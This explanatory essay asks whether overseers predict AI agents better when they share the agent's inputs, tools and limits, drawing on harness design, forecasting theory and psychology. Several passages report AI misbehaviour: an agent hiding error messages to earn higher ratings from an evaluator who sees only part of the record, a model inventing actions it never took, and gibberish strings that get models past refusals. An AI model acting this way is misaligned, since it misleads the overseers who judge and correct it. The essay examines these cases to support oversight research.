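# Predicting an AI agent by giving human overseers its observations, tools and constraints

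## What it means to share an agent's informational position

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in steps. It uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses its next step based on what it read. Its overseer is the person who must judge or anticipate what it will do. The overseer decides which tasks to hand over, which permissions to grant and which results to check, and each decision depends on a forecast of the agent's behavior. One proposal for improving these forecasts is to give the overseer the same inputs, tools and limits as the agent. An overseer in that position may see an obvious reason for a choice that would otherwise look senseless. Evidence on whether this improves prediction comes from psychology and human-factors engineering as well as AI research.

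### One repair from two sides

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. According to the ticket, an Ontario customer's invoice shows no sales tax. The agent gets the ticket, a list of the project's files and a command line. It runs the project's tests. Some fail, and the log is 25,000 characters long.

The agent does not receive all of that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shortens the output of a failing command if it runs past about 10,000 characters. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the model then receives only an excerpt of about that size, taken from the beginning and end. (When a command succeeds, Claude Code saves an overlong output to a file that the agent can search, but a failing command leaves no such file path.) So the agent sees the opening lines, which show that the tests have started, and the closing lines, which list the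 failures: expected 113.00, got 100.00, in a file called tax.py. It opens tax.py and finds that the program uses a tax rate of zero when it has no other. It changes the zero to 13% and runs the tests again. They pass, but they cover only Ontario, and the agent reports the bug fixed.

The overseer has worked on this program for years and knows that the tax rates are in a settings file, which a colleague moved to another folder on Tuesday. The missing middle of the log includes a warning that the program could not find that file. The agent's repair seems bizarre to her because the agent wrote one province's tax rate into a program that serves the whole country, when it only had to correct a path. If asked beforehand, she would have predicted that the agent would correct the path.

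The agent's repair was a fair guess from what it could see, since neither end of the log contains a reference to a settings file. A more careful engineer, or another agent, might have wondered why the rate was zero or searched the full output for warnings.

An agent's *informational position* consists of the observations, tools and constraints it has when it acts. An overseer is in a *matched position* when she has all of these and nothing more. The "nothing more" condition matters in the billing case, where the overseer's problem is that she knows too much.

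### How a language-model agent works

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, the numbered text fragments the model operates on, and the model produces new tokens one after another. These spell out either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call the model requests, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to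 the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a message instead.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It appears to remember earlier steps in a task because the harness resends the entire history with each call. That history keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. The harness usually handles this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. In Claude Code, the model writes a summary, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes. The same guide warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance shows only later. By Anthropic's account, instructions that a user gave only in conversation may not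 survive compaction, while those in the project's standing instruction file do. If a user tells the agent in conversation to leave the database alone, the agent's prompt may no longer contain that instruction two hours later.

The agent loses even the summary between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with a fresh context window, apart from any notes the agent or the user has stored in files. On large jobs, an agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent with a separate context window. The parent agent then gets the subagent's final result but none of the steps behind it. Two parts of one system can therefore have different informational positions, so an overseer needs to know which part she is trying to predict.

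An agent's informational position also includes its limits. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code can read at most 25,000 tokens of a file in one call, and it gets a notice when the view is partial. One of its file-search tools returns at most 100 results. A command can run for two minutes, or up to ten if the agent asks, before the harness moves it to the background. A user can also cap the number of turns a subagent takes.

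The same model can perform quite differently depending on what its harness lets into the context window. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 61.6% when it could filter the output of its tools before that output entered the context window. The comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the second configuration also let the model write code to do the filtering. Still, an overseer who knew only which model was running would not know about a configuration change that raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points.

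### What an overseer can match

Observations seem mostly easy to share, because most of a prompt is text that an overseer can read, but some items can be encrypted. When Codex compacts a long conversation, the new prompt includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The model also receives its reasoning from earlier steps in encrypted form, with a summary in plain text. A Codex user can't read either encrypted item, so in a long session she can at best approximate what the model observes.

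Tools are easier. A person can use the same command line, with the same permissions, in a copy of the same project.

Constraints take particular care, because an agent can be subject to a limit without having any information about it. On Linux, a user can cap the memory available to Claude Code's commands. When the commands exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and Anthropic notes that the result contains no mention of the cap. An overseer who has read about the cap will expect the agent to run a smaller job, but the agent knows only that a command failed for no stated reason, and it may well look for a bug. To share the agent's position, the overseer has to hit the cap herself without having been told about it.

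Overseers still can't share what the model learned in training or how it processes its input. The model may recognize an obscure software library from a single line of an error message, or have a habit learned from old code that nobody on the project has read. A person and a model can also get different things out of the same document, partly because the model processes it as tokens. Anthropic also reports that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, which it calls context rot. People lose track of long documents too, but there is no reason to think that they lose track of the same parts.

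The main dispute about this approach is how much this remainder matters. Anthropic advises engineers that if a human engineer cannot say for certain which tool fits a situation, an agent cannot be expected to do better, which assumes that what is hard for a person is also hard for an agent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents doing safety research are likely to make errors that do not resemble human mistakes. Neither claim is a measurement, since the first is a rule of thumb from building products and the second is a prediction about work that people find hard to check. Both can be true, because missing information can cause people and models alike to fail, and a model can still make errors a person would not when nothing is missing.

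### When the overseer knows less

In the billing example, the overseer knows more than the agent. AI safety researchers have worried more about the reverse. Paul Christiano posed the problem of *informed oversight*, in which a judge who knows less than the agent cannot evaluate its actions well and so cannot reward the right ones.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A, which produces an output *y* and receives a reward *B(y)*. B wants A to do its best by B's standard, *U*. This works if *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot use what it knows to predict the errors in B's score. B's greater intelligence does not guarantee this. Suppose A must hand over part of a solution to a sudoku that has many solutions, and *U* is high only if that part belongs to a complete solution. A solves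 the puzzle and hands over a few of its numbers. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of B's solutions will not contain A's numbers, so B cannot tell whether those numbers belong to a complete solution.

A and B had the same puzzle in front of them, so their positions matched in the terms used above, but B lacked the work A did after reading the puzzle. Arbital's objection to showing B that work is that B could use A's thoughts only by understanding something about A's mental architecture, which an overseer cannot match.

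An overseer who does not know an agent's grounds for acting will be poor at evaluating its output, which is the concern of informed oversight, and at predicting that output in advance. Training may make this knowledge more important. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that if developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

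### Imagining, reading and doing

An overseer can try to share an agent's informational position by imagining it, by reading the agent's actual inputs, or by doing the agent's task under the agent's limits. Evidence for one of these methods does not automatically count for the others.

Imagining an agent's position takes very little effort, and people who build agents recommend it. Zhang (2025), in *How We Build Effective Agents*, asks developers to picture an agent that operates a computer with only a screenshot, an inadequate description of the task and some tools. After it clicks, it can't see the result until the next screenshot arrives. Imagining this can show a developer what information the agent lacks, such as the resolution of the screen. But the exercise is only as accurate as the overseer's understanding of the agent's position. The billing overseer may fail to set aside what she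 knows about the settings file, a failure that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. And if she doesn't know that the harness shortens long logs, she will imagine that the agent has read the warning.

Reading the actual inputs removes that second error. Claude Code stores each message, tool use and result in a file on the user's machine, so the material is often available. But a full record of a run can contain things the agent never received, such as a subagent's steps or tool output that the model filtered out, and these need to be removed. The record also includes what happened next. Zhang's team studies complete runs to find out why an agent made a particular decision, which is useful for repairs but only explains the decision after the fact. To get a forecast, someone has to cut the record off just before the action in question and ask the overseer what the agent will do next.

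Doing the task oneself is the most demanding way to share the agent's position. A person gets the ticket, the file list and the command line, with the same cuts to long output and the same time limits, and tries to fix the bug. Her actions become the forecast. This can reveal things that reading would miss, such as how tempting it is to open tax.py when it is the only file named in the excerpt. But it yields only one person's choice, and it relies more than the other approaches on the assumption that the agent will respond as a person does.

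The billing overseer is the wrong person for this and for the reading, because she already knows where the settings file went. The company would have to ask an engineer from outside the project.

### What to forecast, and how to score it

An overseer might want to predict which action the agent will take, or whether it will succeed. The engineer from outside could do well on the action and badly on the success. From the agent's position, she may correctly predict the edit to tax.py, but she can't tell that it is wrong because the agent's information doesn't include the fact that makes it wrong. The overseer who knows about the settings file would not have predicted the edit, but once someone tells her about it, she can say at once that it will fail. To forecast such failures, a person needs the agent's view to predict the action and her own knowledge to judge it.

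The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true, but it means little without something to compare it with. One comparison is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% if the overseer picks the agent's next action from a list of four. The chance level depends on how the researcher drew up the list, and outside an experiment nobody supplies one. A stricter comparison is the base rate. If the agent begins 70% of its tickets by searching the files, an overseer who always predicts a search first is right 70% of the time without looking at any tickets.

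Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose two overseers predict whether an agent will resolve each of 100 tickets, and it resolves 80. The first overseer gives every ticket an 80% chance. The second gives 50 tickets a 96% chance, and 48 of those succeed; she gives the other 50 a 64% chance, and 32 succeed. Both are well calibrated, which means that events they give a certain probability happen about that often. Both are also 80% accurate, because they think success is more likely than failure on every ticket. But only the second can tell the company which tickets to check. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The first overseer scores 0.16 and the second about 0.13.

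Prediction accuracy also has a limit, because an agent's *policy*, its rule for turning observations into actions, is usually probabilistic, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Suppose the billing agent, restarted many times from the same point, edits tax.py in 70% of runs and looks for a settings file in the other 30%. No method of predicting its next action from that prompt can be right more than 70% of the time in the long run, and an overseer who gives the edit a 70% chance cannot improve that forecast.

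## What the same information adds to a forecast, and when it fails to help

An overseer who reads the agent's prompt still has to work out how the agent will respond to it. If she gets that badly wrong, she would have forecast better without reading the prompt. Information theory gives a way to calculate how much reading the prompt can improve her forecast and how much misjudging the agent's response worsens it.

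### What a forecaster gains and pays

The calculation uses log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the action the agent then took. Lower scores are better. An overseer who gave that action a 50% chance scores 1 bit, one who gave it 25% scores 2 bits, and one who gave it 1% scores 6.6 bits. The Brier score also penalizes confident misses, but by at most 1 each, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

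Let *O* be what the agent observes, *A* its next action and *π* its policy. A forecaster *q* who sees *O* has an expected log loss of

*H(A|O)* + the average, over observations, of *KL(π‖q)*

The first term, the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the agent remains to someone who knows its observations and policy perfectly. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. The billing agent edits tax.py in 70% of runs from the same prompt, so the entropy of that choice is 0.88 bits, and no overseer who sees only the prompt can achieve a lower average log loss.

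The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the forecast. It is the average, weighted by the agent's probabilities, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for each action divided by the forecaster's. The divergence is zero if the forecast matches the policy and positive otherwise. A matched position gives the overseer *O* but not *π*, and the divergence is her penalty for getting *π* wrong.

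An overseer who has the agent's information can be compared with a forecaster who doesn't see the prompt and knows only how often the agent takes each action overall. That forecaster's average log loss is *H(A)*, the entropy of the base rates. The difference between *H(A)* and *H(A|O)* is the mutual information, *I(A;O)*, which is the number of bits by which the observation reduces the loss of someone who knows how the agent uses it. So the overseer forecasts better only if *I(A;O)* is larger than her average divergence.

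Suppose an agent runs a test that fails half the time. It reruns the test with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.1 after a pass, so overall it reruns the test half the time.

| Forecaster | Chance given to a retry after a failure | Chance given to a retry after a pass | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Sees the result, knows the policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
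| Sees the result, unsure about failures | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Sees the result, wrong about failures | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.30 |

The forecaster in the last row would never rerun a failed test without changing something first, and she assumes that the agent won't either. Her probabilities after a pass match the agent's exactly, but her average divergence over all results is 0.83 bits. The observation adds only 0.53 bits, so she forecasts worse than someone who has never seen a test result. Accuracy alone would not show that she does worse. If each forecaster names the action she thinks more likely, this one is right after 90% of passes and 10% of failures, or half the time overall, and someone who knows only the base rates can do no better than half.

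Her forecast failed because she was confident that the agent shared her habits. If she had given the agent even a 33% chance of retrying after a failure, she would have narrowly beaten the base rates. If she had admitted that she had no idea, she would have cut her loss to 0.73.

How much the information helps also depends on the agent. If an agent starts every ticket by searching the files, reading the ticket can't help an overseer predict that step, and any opinion she forms from it can only make her forecast worse. Reading the input is more likely to help when the agent's behavior varies a lot with it. It is also more likely to beat a forecast from base rates when the agent is new, because nobody knows those rates exactly yet, and a forecaster who has to guess them also incurs a penalty for the divergence between her guesses and the true rates.

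### Knowing more than the agent

A matched position excludes anything the agent doesn't know, but in theory this exclusion doesn't improve the forecast. Suppose the billing overseer has the agent's whole prompt and also knows that a colleague moved the settings file. The agent's next action depends only on its prompt and chance, so the move can affect that action only through what the prompt contains. An ideal reasoner would make the same forecast with or without the extra fact, and the expected log loss would still be *H(A|O)*. If the overseer were missing part of the prompt, the extra fact might even help her reconstruct it.

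Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, state the rule for ideal reasoners as the law of iterated expectations. If one person knows everything that another knows, and more, then her best prediction of the other's estimate is simply the estimate that the other's information supports. They suspected that people would instead drift toward their own view:

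prediction = *w* × (estimate from everything the predictor knows) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate from what the other person knows)

The predictor should ignore her extra knowledge, and at *w* = 0 she does. Any *w* above zero is the curse of knowledge, and at *w* = 1 she behaves as if everyone knew what she knows.

In the experiment, 51 business students at Wharton first predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies. For each company, they read a report from Value Line, an investment research service, covering its earnings through 1979 and its prospects. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. Some did this alone, earning a dollar for each guess within 10%. Others traded an asset whose payout equaled the first group's average, so they could lose money by pricing it too high or too low.

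People who knew the actual earnings made guesses that were too close to them. The report on Diamond Shamrock shows how this could happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and the report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, an effect that should shrink. That remark seems like a clear sign of higher earnings to a reader who already knows the 1980 figure, but other readers have little reason to single it out from the many others in the report.

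Neither money nor practice removed the bias. Thirteen students who learned the correct answer after every guess did no better than nineteen who never learned it. Trading cut the bias by about half, apparently because the less biased traders were somewhat more active, but an overseer forecasting alone has no market to correct her. The test of learning was small, with eight companies and 13 people, so someone who checks hundreds of forecasts against an agent's actions might still improve.

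Camerer and colleagues report the most useful result for this question in a footnote. They also asked 31 students to guess the first group's average *without* telling them the 1980 earnings. These students had the same information as the people they were predicting, and their guesses varied around the right answer but were not consistently too high or too low.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the curse of knowledge could worsen an overseer's forecast. Suppose an agent that knew about the moved settings file would edit tax.py in only 5% of runs, while the real agent does so in 70%. An overseer with *w* = 0.5 would put the chance at 37.5%, for an average log loss of 1.19 bits. Someone who knew nothing about the case and said 50% would have a loss of 1 bit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a moderate *w* can make an expert's forecast worse than an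 uninformed guess.

Knowing how a run ended causes a similar problem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, and the other groups were also told, often falsely, that a particular outcome had occurred. Among English-speaking students, those told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

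Fischhoff then told a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the shift was still 9.2 points. He told another group to predict the answers of students who had not known the outcome, which is close to the overseer's task, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither shift was significantly smaller than the original, so telling people to ignore the outcome had very little effect.

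Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Similarly, an engineer who reads an agent's log after the repair has failed is likely to give more weight to a tax rate of zero, and to wonder how the agent missed it.

The exact size of this effect is less certain than the original numbers suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, repeating the experiment in which people try to recover their own earlier view. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original was hard to replicate. The earnings experiment, which used a different task, is separate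 evidence for the broader claim that people can't set aside what they know.

Both experiments favor withholding the extra knowledge from the forecaster over asking her to disregard it, which supports using the outside engineer in the billing case. But the participants were predicting other people. The curse of knowledge is only one source of divergence, and a forecaster without it can still be wrong about how a machine responds.

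### Seeing less than the agent

Even the best possible forecast is less accurate when the overseer lacks some of the information the agent has. In the retry example, suppose she knows the policy exactly but sees the test result through a display that is right nine times out of ten. Her lowest achievable log loss is now 0.68 bits on average, compared with 0.47 for someone who sees the real result. Understanding how the agent thinks can't close this gap, because she is missing information that the agent uses.

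Missing information does more damage if the overseer also grades the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study of training AI systems on feedback from people who see only part of what happened, gives an example in which an agent installs software. The agent can hide error messages by discarding them, and the human sees only the log. If the log is empty after a driver has installed successfully, she can't tell whether the agent hid an error.

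The model represents the human overseer as having a *belief function*, which assigns probability only to histories that would have produced the log she saw. When the log is empty, she believes there was a hidden error with probability *p<sub>H</sub>*. Suppose a run scores 1 point without errors and 0 with an error. If *p<sub>H</sub>* is 0.2, she gives an empty log an expected score of 0.8 and a log with a visible error a score of 0. If the agent is trained on her scores, it gets a higher reward for hiding an error than for leaving it visible.

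A more suspicious evaluator would give the empty log less credit, and how suspicious she should be depends on how often the agent's policy leads it to hide errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that she might reasonably be more suspicious of one kind of log than another, such as a log that is empty from the start and one that shows nothing more after a successful step, because she may expect the agent to behave differently in the two cases. So an evaluator who sees less than the agent has to predict the agent's behavior in order to interpret its record, which makes informed oversight partly a prediction problem.

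### Using oneself as the model

An overseer who has the right information still needs a way to predict the agent's action from the prompt. She probably has no statistical model of the agent, but she can read the same prompt and react to it herself.

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether this is how people understand each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), modern simulation theory began with papers by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became another of its main defenders. On their view, a chess player predicts her opponent's move by imagining that she has the opponent's position and goals, deciding what to do, and attributing that decision to the opponent. She needs no general theory of why people act as they do, because she uses her own decision-making to produce the prediction.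 The rival view, the theory-theory, is that people rely on a largely unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare predicting a person's decision from a theory and predicting it by imagining oneself in that person's place with two ways of predicting how an airplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or test a model in a wind tunnel. With the model, she doesn't need most of the theory, but the model must resemble the airplane in the respects that matter. Likewise, a person's imagined decision is a good forecast of someone else's only if her decision-making works like theirs and she imagines having the right beliefs and desires.

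Daniel Dennett made this point with the example of a suspension bridge. If he imagines being the bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, his answer comes from what he knows about physics, and the pretending adds nothing. Heal and Goldman accepted this about bridges but replied that people are similar enough to one another for one person to serve as a working model of another. An overseer cannot assume that an AI agent is similar enough to her for this to work. If the agent is more like the bridge, she needs a theory of it, and putting herself in its position will not give her one.

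Simulation also comes in two forms, and the evidence for them differs. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1997) distinguishes *actual-situation simulation*, in which the predictor enters the other's situation, from simulation that relies on pretense. You can predict how a distorted room will look to someone at the peephole by looking through it yourself, or what a colleague will get for 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum. Stich and Nichols consider this uncontroversial, but they doubt that people can forecast reliably by *imagining* a situation and letting their decision-making run on imaginary beliefs and desires.

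George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let people examine a coffee mug and asked them to imagine owning it and name the lowest price at which they would sell it back. Shortly afterward, the researchers gave them such a mug and made a real offer. People consistently wanted more for it than they had predicted, so the forecast was wrong even though the predictor and the target were the same person. Observers made a similar error with lottery tickets. People who choose their own ticket demand more to part with it than people who are handed one, but observers who watched a video of someone choosing a ticket did not predict a higher price.

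Heal answered that these results don't show that people never simulate. A predictor may start from the wrong imagined beliefs, her mood may distort the process, or she may override the result because of another belief. Stich and Nichols came to accept this, and their later reply to Heal, *Rethinking Co-cognition*, lists it as a point of agreement. The experiments leave the psychological mechanism open, but their results are clearer for an overseer, who needs an accurate forecast whatever the mechanism. Imagining owning the mug was a poor guide to actually having it, and imagining a screenful of errors may likewise be a poor guide to having to fix them. Experiments in which one person actually shares another's situation are a more direct test.

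People don't always predict others by using themselves as the model, either. Stich and Nichols describe experiments with children by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. A child and a companion both saw that a box held only one kind of sweet. Someone then moved one sweet from the box to a bag, and the companion learned of this without seeing it. Four-year-olds could work out what was in such a bag themselves, but most denied that the companion knew. They seemed to apply the rule that people know only what they have seen. An adult who believes that language models merely match patterns could make the same mistake and predict that an agent will miss an inference that she made at once from the same log.

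Heal limits simulation to steps in which one thought gives a reason for the next. If you know that a friend wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, you can predict the phone call by thinking it through. Thinking it through won't help you predict how the friend will react to an unfamiliar drug, because the drug doesn't work by giving anyone reasons, so you need to know what it does. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols call this restriction unprincipled and propose a different one. They also point out that you could take the drug yourself and see what happens. The overseer of a language model can't do the same, because they can read the model's prompt but can't process it as tokens.

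### Whether a language model is similar enough

The case that AI agents resemble people starts with how they are trained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a language model learns to imitate a huge range of characters by learning to predict human writing, because predicting how a story or a forum argument continues requires some model of what the people in it believe and want. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They conclude that reasoning about the Assistant as one would about a person helps predict its behavior, even though the network that produces it is nothing like a brain.

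One argument for this comes from some odd training results. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. That is puzzling if the model only learned a coding habit, but it makes more sense if the training made a certain kind of character more likely, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably not well-meaning in general. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change did not occur. Following an instruction is no sign of malice, just as a child who plays a bully in a school play isn't learning to be one.

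Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or secrecy. Some of these patterns are active when the model reads about people with the trait, and injecting them into the model makes the Assistant show the trait. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns carried over from human text may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, so this evidence could make models look more human than they are.

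This evidence concerns how models come to behave as they do, but it doesn't measure whether a person's forecasts improve when she treats the model as human. The persona account also explained the training results only after they had surprised researchers, which is weaker support than if it had predicted them.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge differences that count against the similarity between models and people. A model's architecture is very different from a brain, its training is unlike human learning, and it has absorbed far more text than anyone could read. Models can also make mistakes that look strange. Some that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was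 true. Certain strings of near-gibberish, which would not persuade a person, have caused models to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

Marks and colleagues reply that a character in a novel may say water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know any better. On their view, the model is likewise trying to portray a competent assistant, and its own limitations cause errors in the portrayal. That may well save their theory, but an overseer needs to predict the agent's errors too, and the theory implies only that the agent's intentions will be human-like, not its execution. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also predicts that agents' errors will often not resemble human ones. Considering what a person would do may therefore help an overseer predict what an agent will attempt, but be a poor way to predict how it will fail.

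The persona account also creates a difficulty that its defenders do not discuss. A model portraying a character can act as if it were in the character's situation instead of its own. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. An overseer with the same prompt and tools would not have predicted either statement, since nothing in the agent's real position supports them. Someone who knew how much human writing these models are trained on might have. In such cases, sharing the agent's position is a poor guide to its behavior because the model is human-like.

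It is also unclear whether the character accounts for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user planned to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability exercise, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a water supply. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A version of the model that had been through only the first stage of training split its probability about evenly in most variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the model's prediction of the coin flip, even though the Assistant wasn't speaking.

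Marks and colleagues describe views about what lies behind such behavior, ranging from the network being a neutral engine that runs the character to it having alien goals and using the character as a mask. If the mask view is right, understanding the character would not be enough to predict the network. They think their evidence does little to settle which view is correct. They also expect that much heavier training on tasks could make models less like the people in their training data, since systems that learned chess or Go purely by playing had no human character to draw on. Their impression is that this had not happened by the end of 2025, though such training grew substantially that year.

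### Where reasons stop and mechanism begins

Heal's restriction suggests asking which of an agent's steps follow from the meaning of what it has read, a more precise question than whether models are like people. For example, the agent reads that the test expected 113.00 and got 100.00, infers that the tax is missing, and opens tax.py. Other steps may depend on features of the input that give no reason for taking them, such as the order of a file list or the amount of irrelevant text before the error message. If Heal's restriction holds for language models, sharing the agent's information should help an overseer predict the first kind of step but do little for the second.

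Heal and her critics were arguing about people, so the idea needs testing on an agent. One could take prompts from real runs, cut each off just before an action, and make two edited versions. The first changes the meaning, for instance by restoring the warning about the missing settings file. The second keeps the meaning but changes the form, by rewording the instructions or shuffling the file list. Running the agent many times on every version gives an estimate of its policy. People who see the same versions, without knowing which edit was which, give their own probabilities for the agent's next action. The difference between their forecasts and the policy is the divergence in the formula, measured separately for each kind of edit.

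If people correctly predict how the agent responds to changes in meaning but miss the shifts caused by form, Heal's restriction would be a good guide to when it is worth giving overseers the agent's observations, tools and constraints. If they miss both, the agent doesn't reason enough like a person for people to use themselves as a model of it, and the overseer should go back to base rates. People might also predict some of the shifts caused by form. For example, an engineer who has just scrolled through 20 pages of test output might overlook the same line as the agent. That would count against Heal's restriction, and people could only produce this result by doing the task, or at least reading all 20 pages.

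## Experiments on people predicting other people from the same position

People have the same kind of mind, so a person's own reaction is a reasonable first guess at someone else's. This makes predicting other people the most favorable test of whether sharing a position helps. If it didn't help there, we would have little reason to expect it to help people predict an AI agent. Researchers have tried showing predictors what the other person saw, asking them to imagine being that person, and having them act out that person's part. The results depend heavily on which method they used.

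### Seeing what the other person saw

In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) asked 12 people to look at 50 pictures, ranging from very negative to very positive, and rate how each one made them feel. A webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then predicted the ratings. Some saw the pictures, some saw the recordings of the faces, and some saw both.

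Predictors who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who saw only the faces. In one experiment they did better 92% of the time, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires ‘Being’ Them, Not Reading Them* (2017), although that figure doesn't measure how large their advantage was. Seeing the faces as well as the pictures didn't improve accuracy further, even though a face might show how one person's reaction differs from the usual one.

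Predictors also had a poor sense of which method worked. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading Them* describes four follow-up experiments. When predictors could choose between the picture and the face, only about half chose the picture. When they could choose again before every prediction, they picked it only about 48% of the time. Predictions from the pictures were more accurate even after the researchers told the people being filmed to make their faces as readable as possible. In the last experiment, people tried to recall how they had felt a month earlier. They expected to do better by watching recordings of their own faces, but did better by looking at the pictures again.

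Zhou and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Predictors overrated how much a face reveals and underrated how similarly people react to the same thing. The method works because of this similarity, which can extend to failures. Navarro Baez et al. (2024), in *Predicting the memorability of scene pictures*, found that people could better predict which pictures others would remember if they had done the memory task themselves. They cite earlier experiments in which participants watched a long series of images and reported any repeats. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the pictures' recognition rates in one half correlated at 0.75 with those in the other. People tend to remember and miss the same pictures, so one person's lapses help predict another's.

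Researchers could run the same calculation with people as one half and an agent as the other. If people and the agent tend to fail the same tasks, an overseer can learn something about the agent's failures by attempting its tasks. If the correlation is near zero, her own failures won't help her predict the agent's, however closely she copies its position.

Ratings and memories are responses to a single picture, but an agent chooses after a series of steps, and people may mispredict a series even when they know what each step is like. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. One group went through material piece by piece and stopped once they had made up their minds. The other group saw a sample, so they knew exactly what to imagine, and predicted how many pieces they would need. They predicted more pieces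 than the first group used. An overseer who has read the first file an agent opened could make the same mistake if she expects it to read five more before it edits anything.

### Being told to imagine it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) used 25 experiments to test the usual advice for understanding someone, which is to put yourself in their shoes. In each experiment, some participants were told to adopt the other person's perspective, and a control group was not. Beforehand, the researchers described several of the tests to 336 other people, 68% of whom expected the instruction to improve accuracy.

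Fifteen of the experiments used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face or telling a real smile from a fake one. Nine used more natural judgments, such as predicting which activities a romantic partner would like or which jokes a new acquaintance would like. In one of these nine, MBA students played either a manager who hoped for promotion or the boss giving the appraisal. After talking for 20 minutes, each estimated how the other rated the manager's chances. On one of the two estimates, students who had tried to take the other's perspective were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other students, a difference just short of statistical significance.

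Across all 25 experiments, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. They had not ignored it, since in the tests with strangers, people who received it reported trying harder to adopt the other's perspective and took longer to answer.

In the last experiment, asking the other person worked better than imagining their perspective. The experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted the other's ratings of 20 opinion statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Random answers would match about three times. Predictors who used whatever method they liked got 4.9 exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view got 4.0. Those who spent five minutes asking their partner about the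 statements got 8.6, even though they heard the answers in words and had to convert them into numbers.

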